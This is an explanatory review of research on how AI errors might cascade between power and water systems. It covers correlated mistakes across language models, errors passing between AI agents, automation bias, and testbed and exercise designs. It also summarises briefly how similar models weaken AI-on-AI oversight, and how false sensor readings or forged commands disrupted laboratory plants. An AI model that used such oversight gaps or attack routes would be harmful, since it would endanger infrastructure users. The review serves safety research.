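Incident reports rarely show exactly what an AI system contributed, but researchers can test single steps of a possible cascade under controlled conditions. The best-supported finding is that different language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. AI agents can also pass errors to one another, although checking often reduces them. People sometimes accept wrong advice that they had the means to reject, and AI controllers can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Most of these experiments involve exam questions, office tasks or simulations, so their results do not directly measure the risk to power or water systems.

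### Different models, same mistakes

Suppose a power company and a water company use different AI models, and each model makes a serious error on 2% of days. If the errors are independent, both models err on 0.04% of days (0.02 × 0.02). If the errors are correlated, the figure is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the error rate and *ρ* is the correlation, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. With a correlation of 0.5, both models err on 1.02% of days, about 25 times as often. Over 10,000 days, that means 102 joint errors instead of 4. Each company would see about 200 errors of its own in either case, so neither could detect the difference from its own records.

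*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a general form of this formula to study 15 openly available language models. Pairs of models judged the same true-or-false claims, and their errors on the false claims had an average correlation of 0.25. If each model erred on 2% of the false claims, that correlation would make joint errors about 13 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. However, the models in the experiment erred far more often than that. Both models in a pair accepted 13% of the false claims, and the correlation may be higher or lower when errors are rarer.

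Two models that fail on the same question can also give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the kind of correlation used in the formula. Shared mistakes matter because opposite errors can offset each other. A utility that forecasts too little demand may be able to get power from a neighbour that forecast too much, but a neighbour that also forecast too little would have none to spare.

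The same team simulated how shared judgments affect a whole job market. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas unrelated rankings would have shut out 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and some employers drew the same model, so shared errors explain only part of the gap.

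Models from the same company tend to make similar mistakes, and models from different companies also make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. They measured how much more the models agreed than their accuracy alone would predict. In a simplified version of their measure, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they matched on 91%, they would score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The scores rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. All the tests were multiple-choice, and Goel and colleagues could not establish why the mistakes were becoming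 more similar.

Better models can fail together less often even when their errors are more correlated. For example, if two models improve from a 10% error rate with an error correlation of 0.2 to a 2% error rate with a correlation of 0.5, the share of cases where both fail drops from 2.8% to 1.02%. But when one model fails, the chance that the other also fails rises from 28% to 51%, so the second model is a weaker backup even though both are more reliable.

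Choosing a model from another family may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge claims from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Using different families should help more when errors are rare, because chance then accounts for a smaller share of joint errors. By the formula, the same drop in correlation would remove about a sixth of joint errors at a 20% error rate and about a quarter at 2%.

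Correlations between pairs are also not enough to show how often a whole group fails together. Three operators might each have a model that fails on half of all days, a rate exaggerated to keep the arithmetic simple. In one country, four outcomes are equally likely: no failure, or a failure of A and B, of A and C, or of B and C. In another country, the equally likely outcomes are a failure of A alone, of B alone, of C alone, or of all three. In both countries, each pair fails together on a quarter of days, as it would if the models failed independently. But all three fail together on a quarter of days in the second country and never in the first.

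*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an excess of such group failures in real models. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. The excess comes from only a few problems, and a handful of mistakes in the answer key could account for part of it. If it is real, a regulator who measured only how often pairs of operators failed together would underestimate the chance of a sector-wide failure.

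Forecasting is closer to what utilities use AI for. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The questions covered subjects such as geopolitics and health, not electricity demand. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro interprets as the three systems acting almost like one.

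That interpretation is too strong because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, and the shared outcome alone makes the models' errors correlate. If two forecasters picked unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. The 0.77 therefore cannot replace the 0.5 in the worked example.

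A cold spell that nobody foresees can still be dangerous because it leaves every utility short at once, but this would happen whether the forecasts came from AI models, older statistical methods or people. To show that AI had increased the risk, a researcher would have to show that utilities' AI forecasts were more correlated with one another than the forecasts they replaced.

Operators could look for some shared errors before an outcome is known. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error. With the models' bias towards answering "yes" removed, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It cannot catch a mistake that a model makes consistently. If a utility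 asked two models whether demand would exceed 10,000 megawatts and whether it would stay below that level, two models that both confidently predicted 9,400 would pass, even if demand later exceeded 10,000.

### Errors that pass between AI agents

Shared mistakes lead to common-mode failures, whereas in a cascade one system's error causes another's. Researchers can test for a cascade by planting an error in a group of AI agents and tracking it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) put an error into the first agent's instructions. When the agents worked in a chain, the error passed from one to the next, and the share of agents that had adopted it rose in steps.

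Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared errors given to every agent with errors given to one agent, which had to spread to affect the others. The agents answered questions that required combining facts from several documents. The team tested three versions of the Qwen language model and six ways of organising the agents, including voting, debate and a hierarchy. Factual errors in the material all agents shared lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while errors in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The strongest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when all agents received them.

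In these tests, a shared cause did far more damage than an error spreading from a single point. If infrastructure behaves similarly, a corrupted weather feed that many operators use would be more dangerous than one operator's bad forecast. But the agents were answering encyclopedia-style questions and had no instruments to check whether a statement was true.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. They report much larger figures for the growth of errors, with teams of independent agents amplifying errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator that checked the work amplifying them 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, not the number of failed tasks. A single agent failed 53% of tasks, an independent team 63% and a coordinated team 54%.

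The agents in the independent teams also exchanged no messages, since the system only joined their answers together. No agent could mislead another, so the figure of 17.2 is poor evidence that errors spread between agents.

The same experiments provide better evidence that checking works. Teams whose agents or coordinator checked the work made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. The reduction reached 31.4% in financial analysis, where numerical answers are easier to verify. Demand forecasts and water pressures are also numbers, so they may be as easy to check. But fewer factual errors did not always mean more completed tasks. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every type of team did worse than a single agent.

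Errors can also decrease as agents revise each other's work. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, passed questions on ten subjects, such as vaccines and black holes, along chains of two or three agents. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. This may be because agents can delete doubtful claims or make them vague, and can lose correct details in the same way. A warning that passed through three AI summaries might contain fewer false statements but no longer name the failing pump.

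The ratio of the final score to the first, 0.64, compares the quality of two answers. It does not count failures, so it is not a propagation rate. The scores also depend partly on another language model's judgment of what was true.

More capable agents may not be better at correcting each other. *Position* (2026), which argues that safety depends on how agents interact, reports that large models agreed almost completely and corrected each other very little, while small models stayed more independent. This would fit the finding by Goel and colleagues that better models make more similar mistakes, since an agent cannot easily correct an error it would have made itself.

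An uncorrected error can go unnoticed for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors to their origin in 95 failed runs of agent systems and reports a median of five recorded steps between the origin and the first visible symptom. In one set of runs, misread observations (comparable to a misread sensor in a control room) took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for invented facts. That set included only ten misread observations.

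In 90% of the failed runs of one of the systems, no agent used available evidence that contradicted the error. In 41% of them, the system detected trouble but did not respond effectively. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents caught an error in time.

### Staff who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice from an AI system usually causes harm only if somebody accepts it. Psychologists call excessive reliance on such advice automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave volunteers a simulated flight task with instruments that were always correct. Some volunteers also had a computer aid that was usually right. They tended to miss events that the aid did not report, and they followed some of its recommendations even when the instruments contradicted them.

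Wrong AI suggestions also mislead trained professionals. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 82% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

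Those percentages do not carry over to a control room. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave the radiologists some reason to distrust them. A dispatcher whose forecasting tool makes a serious error about once every 50 days might trust it more than the radiologists trusted theirs. But the dispatcher may also have a second forecast, live measurements and a colleague to consult. Rating a scan also differs from deciding within minutes whether to disconnect a district.

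The review by Thapa and colleagues describes a hypothetical control-room scenario in which a hurried operator accepts unsafe advice. Researchers could test this by putting trained operators in a simulator and randomly giving them correct advice, wrong advice or none, with more or less time to decide.

The difference test requires a group that receives no advice. If 60 of 100 operators choose an unsafe action after wrong advice, and 20 of 100 do so without advice, the advice accounts for about 40 of the 60 unsafe choices. A study that reported only the 60 would overstate the effect of the advice.

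### AI controllers in unfamiliar conditions

Some AI systems control equipment directly. Engineers often train these controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and learns from the results. A controller may perform well in the conditions the simulator produces but badly in others, such as record cold, a broken sensor, or an unusual combination of power lines out of service.

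France's transmission operator, RTE, has organised public competitions in which AI controllers run a simulated grid. In 2020, one contest included surprise disconnections of power lines and another varied the share of renewable energy. Even the winning controllers lost control of the grid in some test scenarios. Competitors could practise on similar disturbances, so the contests tested how well controllers handled familiar kinds of disturbance more than new ones.

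A controller can have this weakness even if its average performance is good. For example, a controller might never fail on ordinary days but fail on half of all extreme days. If extreme days occur once in 500 days, it would fail on one day in 1,000 overall and have a 74% chance of completing a test of 300 randomly chosen days without a failure. Its failures would come on days when neighbouring utilities were also under strain and had little power to spare. A useful test would therefore include many extreme days and report their results separately. It would also have to cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker can look for the conditions in which a controller fails, whereas weather produces them only by chance.

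As a safeguard, *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) proposes checkpoints where a controller tests a model's confidence before using its output. If confidence is too low, the controller refers the decision to a person or switches to a fallback. The paper describes this as an open research problem and presents no trials. The main difficulty is that a model can be confident and wrong, especially in conditions unlike its training. Human review can also fail when many systems request it at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

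Xing and Lin also suggest saving resources by reducing backup checks when the risk is low or energy is limited. That rule could be dangerous in a power grid because it would reduce checks during a shortage, when a controller's mistakes would do the most harm.

### Why the results cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying one probability from each type of experiment would not give a sound estimate of the risk of a whole cascade, because the experiments measured different things from those the estimate requires.

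| Step | What the experiments measured | What an estimate for infrastructure would need |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Wrong answers to exam questions, claims and general forecasts | Simultaneous errors in the models that operators actually use |
| Spread between agents | The quality of text and the completion of computer tasks | The effect of one operator's AI output on another operator's equipment |
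| Human checking | Ratings of scans and responses in a simulated flight | How often control-room staff accept wrong advice in an emergency |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Control of a simulated grid | Failures in extreme conditions, with protective equipment in place |

Multiplying the failure rates of each step may give the wrong probability for the whole chain if the rates were measured in ordinary conditions, even if each measurement is perfect. Suppose a forecast is far too low on 2% of nights, staff overlook half of such errors, and neighbouring utilities have no power to spare on 2% of nights. Multiplying these rates gives a power cut on one night in 5,000. But extreme cold could cause both the bad forecasts and the lack of spare power, so that they fall on the same nights. If staff are also busier on those nights and overlook 80% of the errors, the power cut happens on about one night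 in 60.

That figure could greatly overstate the risk to the water supply. If a backup generator or a full water tower prevents 95% of power cuts from emptying the mains, the town loses its water on about one night in 1,250. Experiments on language models leave out these safeguards, along with reserve power stations, protective relays and engineers who can operate a valve by hand. They also leave out the possibility that a safeguard makes matters worse, as automatic health checks did in the Amazon outage of October 2025.

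An experiment on a complete chain would need to run the AI system, staff, equipment and safeguards together, which testbeds and linked simulations are designed to do. It would also need to measure how often the safeguards fail at the same time as the AI system, because a generator that starts in 95% of routine tests may be less reliable in the cold that caused the bad forecast.

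## Testbeds, linked simulations and exercises

A testbed is a physical or simulated copy of infrastructure on which researchers can safely introduce faults. A few testbeds join systems from different sectors, so researchers can cut the power and see whether the water stops. Researchers have caused failures to spread between systems this way, mostly in simulation. Some of their institutions have also tested AI systems, but usually one at a time and within a single sector.

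### Facilities that could produce a cascade on purpose

The options range from small laboratory plants to software that anyone can download.

| Facility | Sectors | Scale | Who may use it | AI components tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTrust, Singapore | Power and water, physically joined | Laboratory plants that handle 5 to 10 gallons of water a minute | Universities, companies and governments, for a fee | Yes, for detecting attacks |
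| Idaho National Laboratory, US | Power, with separate platforms for water, transport and other sectors | Full-size power lines of up to 345 kilovolts | Government, industry and universities | Testing programme launched in 2025 |
| HELICS, US | Power, communications, gas, water and transport | Software designed to link more than 10 million simulators | Anyone | None listed, but users can attach them |
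| CReDo, UK | Power, water and telecoms | Computer model of real networks | Participating network operators | No, AI only helps to build the model |

iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, has a power testbed called EPIC and two water testbeds. SWaT treats water and WaDi distributes it. EPIC has two generators, solar panels and batteries, and after an upgrade it can power both water plants at once. According to iTrust's *Electric Power and Intelligent Control (EPIC)*, this lets researchers study how an attack on a power plant affects the infrastructure that depends on it. Outside users can rent the testbeds, as iTrust's *A one-of-a-kind garden of testbeds* explains, or work on them remotely during Singapore office hours.

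Researchers have already tested machine learning as a defence on EPIC. In one experiment, a program predicted a battery's normal charging current, and a controller cut the power when the measured current rose too far above the prediction. This stopped both simulated attacks. A wrong prediction could also cut the power, so the same set-up could test whether an AI error in the power system would stop the water plants.

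*Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex (CITRC)* (2026), from the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), describes a full-scale desert test range with 16 miles of transmission line and 5 miles of distribution line, where staff can create real faults in real weather. INL also has control-system platforms for oil and gas, chemicals, transport and water treatment, but describes them as separate. Researchers would have to connect them before they could study how failures cross between sectors.

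*TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes the laboratory's programme for testing AI tools on its grid. At the opening workshop, many vendors acknowledged that the industry had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of these tools. Another American testbed, Mjölnir, opened at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in April 2026. According to CESER (2026), the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, utilities and vendors upload an AI model and run simulated attacks on it. Users can compare models on Mjölnir, but testing a single model cannot show how that model's failure would affect a water company.

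Sandia National Laboratories has developed an AI controller that adjusts solar inverters, batteries and other devices to keep local voltage steady. The team tested it in simulation, then with real inverters connected to a simulated grid, and finally at two sites in Texas, one of which includes a data centre. In the field, voltage was closer to normal during a full day with the controller on than during a full day with it off, according to Sandia's *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*. However, comparing two days cannot fully separate the controller's effect from differences in weather and demand.

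HELICS is software for co-simulation, in which separate simulators run together and exchange data. For example, a power simulator might calculate the state of the grid for the next five minutes and output that a substation has lost power. The water simulator would then switch off the pumps supplied by that substation, calculate how far the tanks fall, and send back how much less electricity the water company is using. Both would then move on to the next five minutes. US national laboratories built HELICS to study power grids and their communications, and users have since applied it to gas, water, weather and transport. It works with Python, a common language for AI models, so a researcher could attach an AI forecaster as another simulator.

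CReDo is a digital twin, a computer model of particular real assets and the connections between them. It combines data from network operators with flood and weather data to estimate which assets would fail, and which others would then fail because they depend on them. According to *CReDO+*, a page from DAFNI, the platform that hosts the model, operators sign a data-sharing agreement before joining and can see that a failure began in another company's network without seeing the details. As of October 2026, CReDo did not use live data, so it suited planning rather than managing an emergency. CReDo does not test AI systems themselves, and the "AI" in the project's diagrams refers, in CReDo (2024), to Bayesian inference, a statistical method that helps estimate whether an asset will fail.

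### Faults that researchers made cross

*Cascading Failures in Interconnected Power-to-Water Networks* (Pournaras, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) describes the most detailed experiment on failures crossing from power to water, which was entirely simulated. The researchers used a standard test grid with 118 nodes and 186 lines, and C-Town, a water network modelled on a real one. They connected C-Town's five pumping stations and one of its valves to six of the grid's nodes. In each simulation, they removed one line, let the redirected power overload other lines, and then, for 12 hours, switched off whatever had lost its supply. They ran 22,320 simulations, covering every combination of the line removed, six levels of spare grid capacity, two starting times and ten sets of tank water levels.

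The results depended heavily on how much spare capacity the power lines had. The table gives averages over all the line failures, and the water figures are for power cuts that began at noon.

| Spare capacity on each line | Connections still powered, out of six | Water demand met over two days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 87.2% |
| 40% | 5.2 | 97.1% |
| 80% | 5.8 | 99.0% |

With no spare capacity, every line failure caused a water shortage, and 56 of the 186 failures, some on lines far from the pumps, cut power to all six connections. With the most spare capacity, only about 20% of line failures caused any shortage, and about 2% caused severe shortages. In the simulations by Hoff and colleagues described at the start, 4% of runs ended with a water outage. These studies used different networks and measures, but the range from 4% to 100% suggests that simulated crossing rates depend at least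 as much on the chosen settings as on real infrastructure.

When Pournaras and colleagues removed a power line whose loss stopped the main pumping station, C-Town still received about 85% of the water it needed. A 12-hour power cut takes up a quarter of the two simulated days, and one that starts at noon covers hours of high demand, so stored water must have made up much of the shortfall. A longer cut would probably have done disproportionate damage once the tanks were empty.

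CReDo has simulated failures crossing between sectors on a model of real networks, using data from UK Power Networks, Anglian Water and BT. In a simulated one-in-500-year coastal flood, water put 79 assets out of action, and another 230 failed because they depended on assets that had already failed. The method described earlier for power lines gives a propagation rate of 230/309, or about 0.74. Frontier Economics' *CReDo Phase 2* (2023) does not break down the 230 by sector, and it withholds the paths of the cascades as confidential. Many of the 230 may have been small substations that lost their supply from larger ones. At least some failures seem to have crossed sectors, because one flooded substation supplied water and telecoms sites that made it rank higher for the whole system than for its owner.

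The flood results also show why companies might want to model such crossings together. Spending £1.1 million on the assets that matter most to the whole system would avoid £17.2 million of damage, compared with £15.0 million if each company spent its share on the assets that matter most to itself. The model makes the strong assumptions that every outage lasts 48 hours and that nobody brings in a mobile generator or reroutes supplies, so it probably overstates the size of the cascade. But it also misses some failures because it leaves out BT's mobile network.

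Physical experiments are rarer. *Cascading effects of cyber-attacks on interconnected critical infrastructure* (2021) examined how attacks affected SWaT and WaDi, two water-sector plants connected by a single valve. A failure that passed through the valve would therefore cascade without crossing sectors. In an experiment on WaDi alone, researchers cut off the water to a consumer's tank by falsifying sensor readings, according to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021).

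In a laboratory grid in Aachen, Germany, an attack on the communications network changed the power supply. The attacker intercepted messages between the control centre and a remote station, and sent false commands that changed the output of a solar inverter. *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids* (2023) used this attack to check a co-simulator called Wattson, and the simulated power measurements closely matched the real ones over 20 runs. Most models of linked systems have not been checked this well. However, the laboratory grid was small and its equipment followed commands exactly, which made it fairly easy to simulate.

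### A minimal experiment with AI

None of these experiments tested whether AI makes a crossing more likely. A small co-simulation could, using a power grid like the one above, a water network like C-Town and a set of forecasts. Each run would have four steps:

1. The researcher picks a day from historical records, with its weather, power demand and water demand.
2. The power company schedules its power stations according to a demand forecast, and the water company fills its tanks according to another.
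3. A power line fails at a set time.
4. The simulators run for two days, and the researcher counts a crossing if any customers lose their water.

The researcher would repeat the same days and faults in four versions of the experiment. The companies would use AI forecasts in two versions and conventional forecasts in the other two. In each pair, they would share one model in one version and have separate models in the other. Without the version in which they share a conventional model, the researcher could not tell whether any harm came from AI or from sharing a model.

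Sharing an AI model could matter because a fault is most likely to cross between sectors when the grid is short of power and the tanks are low. Suppose these conditions occur together only when both forecasts are badly wrong, and that each forecast is badly wrong in 22% of runs on the difficult days chosen for the experiment. If the errors are unrelated, both forecasts are badly wrong in 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%, of runs. A correlation of 0.3 would raise this to 10%, by the formula given earlier. Separate AI models may also make related mistakes, so the difference between the shared and separate arms could be less than five percentage points.

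To detect a rise in crossings from 5% to 10%, the researcher needs about 430 runs per arm. This assumes the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With crossing rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs per arm is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 7.85 comes from those two standards. Here this gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09)/0.0025, or 432. All four arms would need about 1,720 runs. If each took a minute, one computer would finish in little more than a day.

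Physical equipment is much slower because staff have to refill tanks and reset controls after each run. The last column of the table assumes one run per working day, 250 working days a year and only two arms.

| Crossings in one arm | Crossings in the other | Runs per arm | Time on physical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 8 months |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 3.4 years |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,700 | 37 years |
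| 5% | 6% | 8,200 | 65 years |

Running the same faults in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed, because the researcher can compare the arms fault by fault. If AI adds crossings on 5% of faults and prevents none, about 160 faults, each run in both arms, are enough. If it adds crossings on 8% and prevents them on 3%, the researcher needs about 340. This pairing is easy in software, where every tank can start at exactly the same level, but harder in a laboratory.

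More runs help only if they differ in ways that matter. If the historical records contain ten extremely cold nights, 430 runs based on them still cover only ten nights, and a forecasting model could do unusually well or badly on those nights by chance. The researcher should therefore use records from many years and places, and test the AI models only on days that were not in their training data.

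A further version of the experiment could apply the route test by giving the pumping stations generators that never fail. The water shortages this prevented would be those in which the failure crossed through the power supply, and any that remained would have another cause, such as a false forecast that delayed pumping.

The experiment would measure crossings per fault, not per year. If AI doubled the share of line faults that crossed but also prevented half of the faults, the yearly number of crossings would stay the same. Estimating yearly crossings in a real town would therefore also require the frequency of faults, which utilities' outage records can help supply.

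### Whether the results would carry over

A testbed contains only what its builders include. The first version of CReDo covered part of one town, an area "too small to show interesting network interactions", according to the National Digital Twin programme's *CReDo Technical Report 4* (2022). That version also assumed that an asset fails whenever one it depends on fails. A small area can leave out failures that cross sectors, while that assumption exaggerates them, so it is hard to say whether the results overstated or understated them.

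Size also affects timing. A laboratory tank might empty in minutes, while a town's water tower may last for hours. Researchers can rescale the times in software, but it is harder to make a small physical plant respond at the speed of a large one.

Simulations usually leave out people and contracts. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) lists a June 2026 lesson called "Loss of Telecommunications due to Lack of Contractor Oversight", and the American flight stoppage of November 2026 also began with a contractor's installation. A simulator that assumes technicians make no mistakes would produce neither event. A simulator without people would also miss the dispatcher who distrusts a strange forecast and calls a colleague, so omitting people can make a system look either safer or more fragile than it is.

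Experiments often simplify the AI supplier too. Thapa and colleagues contrast research that assumes transparent models and offline tests with operators' reliance on old equipment and models they cannot inspect. A realistic test would let the supplier update its model without notice, respond late or go offline. Sandia's engineers reported that simulations can miss such communication problems, which is one reason they tested their controller with real equipment before taking it into the field.

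Replaying a recorded outage would make an experiment more realistic. An analyst could take the weather, demand and equipment failures from a freezing night, replace the utility's forecast with one from an AI model, and simulate what would have followed. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* shows how to build outage scenarios for a joint model of power and communications. The recording is reliable only until the new forecast changes a decision. If the AI model would have led the utility to start another power station, the recorded power flows no longer apply, and the results from then on depend on the simulator.

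Utilities could also run an AI system alongside the existing one, giving it live data but no control, and record what it would have done. A power company and a water company that did this together could measure how often their models fail at the same time. With the error rates in the earlier example, they would expect about one joint error every seven years if the errors were unrelated, but almost four a year if the correlation were 0.5. They could therefore detect a strong correlation in as little as one year. They could not learn whether staff would have noticed the errors, because nobody would have been relying on the forecasts.

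### Exercises and stress tests

Exercises involve real people, whom simulations leave out. GridEx, which NERC holds every two years, is the largest exercise for the North American grid. Staff respond to a scripted emergency from their own workplaces, and executives discuss it in a separate tabletop session. The 2023 exercise simulated a severe cyber and physical attack and involved more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations, including gas and telecoms companies, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*.

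The exercise revealed problems that would not show up in a model of pumps and power lines. Daily Energy Insider reported that the executives' recommendations included finding ways to keep voice and data links working, preparing for long disruptions to energy markets, and improving coordination between industry and government. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water companies, considered several of the recommendations relevant to its own sector, including one to make technical information clear to other teams and outside partners. Otherwise, in a real cascade, a water company might get an accurate warning from the grid operator and not realise that its pumps were about to stop.

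Participation in GridEx VIII, the November 2025 exercise, rose by nearly 50%, according to SecurityWeek. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) describes a scenario involving a sporting event, drones and military threats. Neither account mentions a failing AI system. A future exercise could easily add one, for example by giving dispatchers a plausible but badly wrong forecast.

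Financial regulators run similar tests. In 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack that had damaged the databases of their core systems, and 28 of them had to carry out an actual recovery test. The ECB assumed that the attack had succeeded because it was testing recovery.

There are few public examples of AI scenarios. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024 and used them to write a guide to sharing information about such incidents, published in January 2025. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI stress tests, which suggests that neither had yet done so. The committee was worried about a shock to financial markets. A test of cross-sector cascades would also need electricity and telecoms companies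 to take part.

A scripted scenario cannot show how often cascades happen, because the organisers decide in advance that one will. If 15,000 participants respond to the same scripted telephone network failure, they have still experienced only one imaginary event. Participants also know the date months ahead, so the right people are more likely to be at their desks than on an ordinary night.

Singapore's annual infrastructure security exercise is less scripted. Teams of attackers try to break into iTrust's connected testbeds, and the organisers do not know beforehand how far each team will get (iTrust, 2025). But the results measure how often skilled, invited attackers succeed, so they are little help in estimating how often real attacks or accidents occur.

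Exercises can still measure how organisations respond once a failure has begun. If 50 of 250 organisations acted on a false forecast, the estimated share would be 20%, give or take about 5 percentage points, although organisations that volunteer for exercises may be better prepared than others. Organisers could also randomly give half of the participants a wrong AI forecast and the other half a wrong forecast from a conventional model. With 125 organisations in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference if 20% of one group and 40% of the other acted on the forecast, provided the groups did not discuss it with each other.
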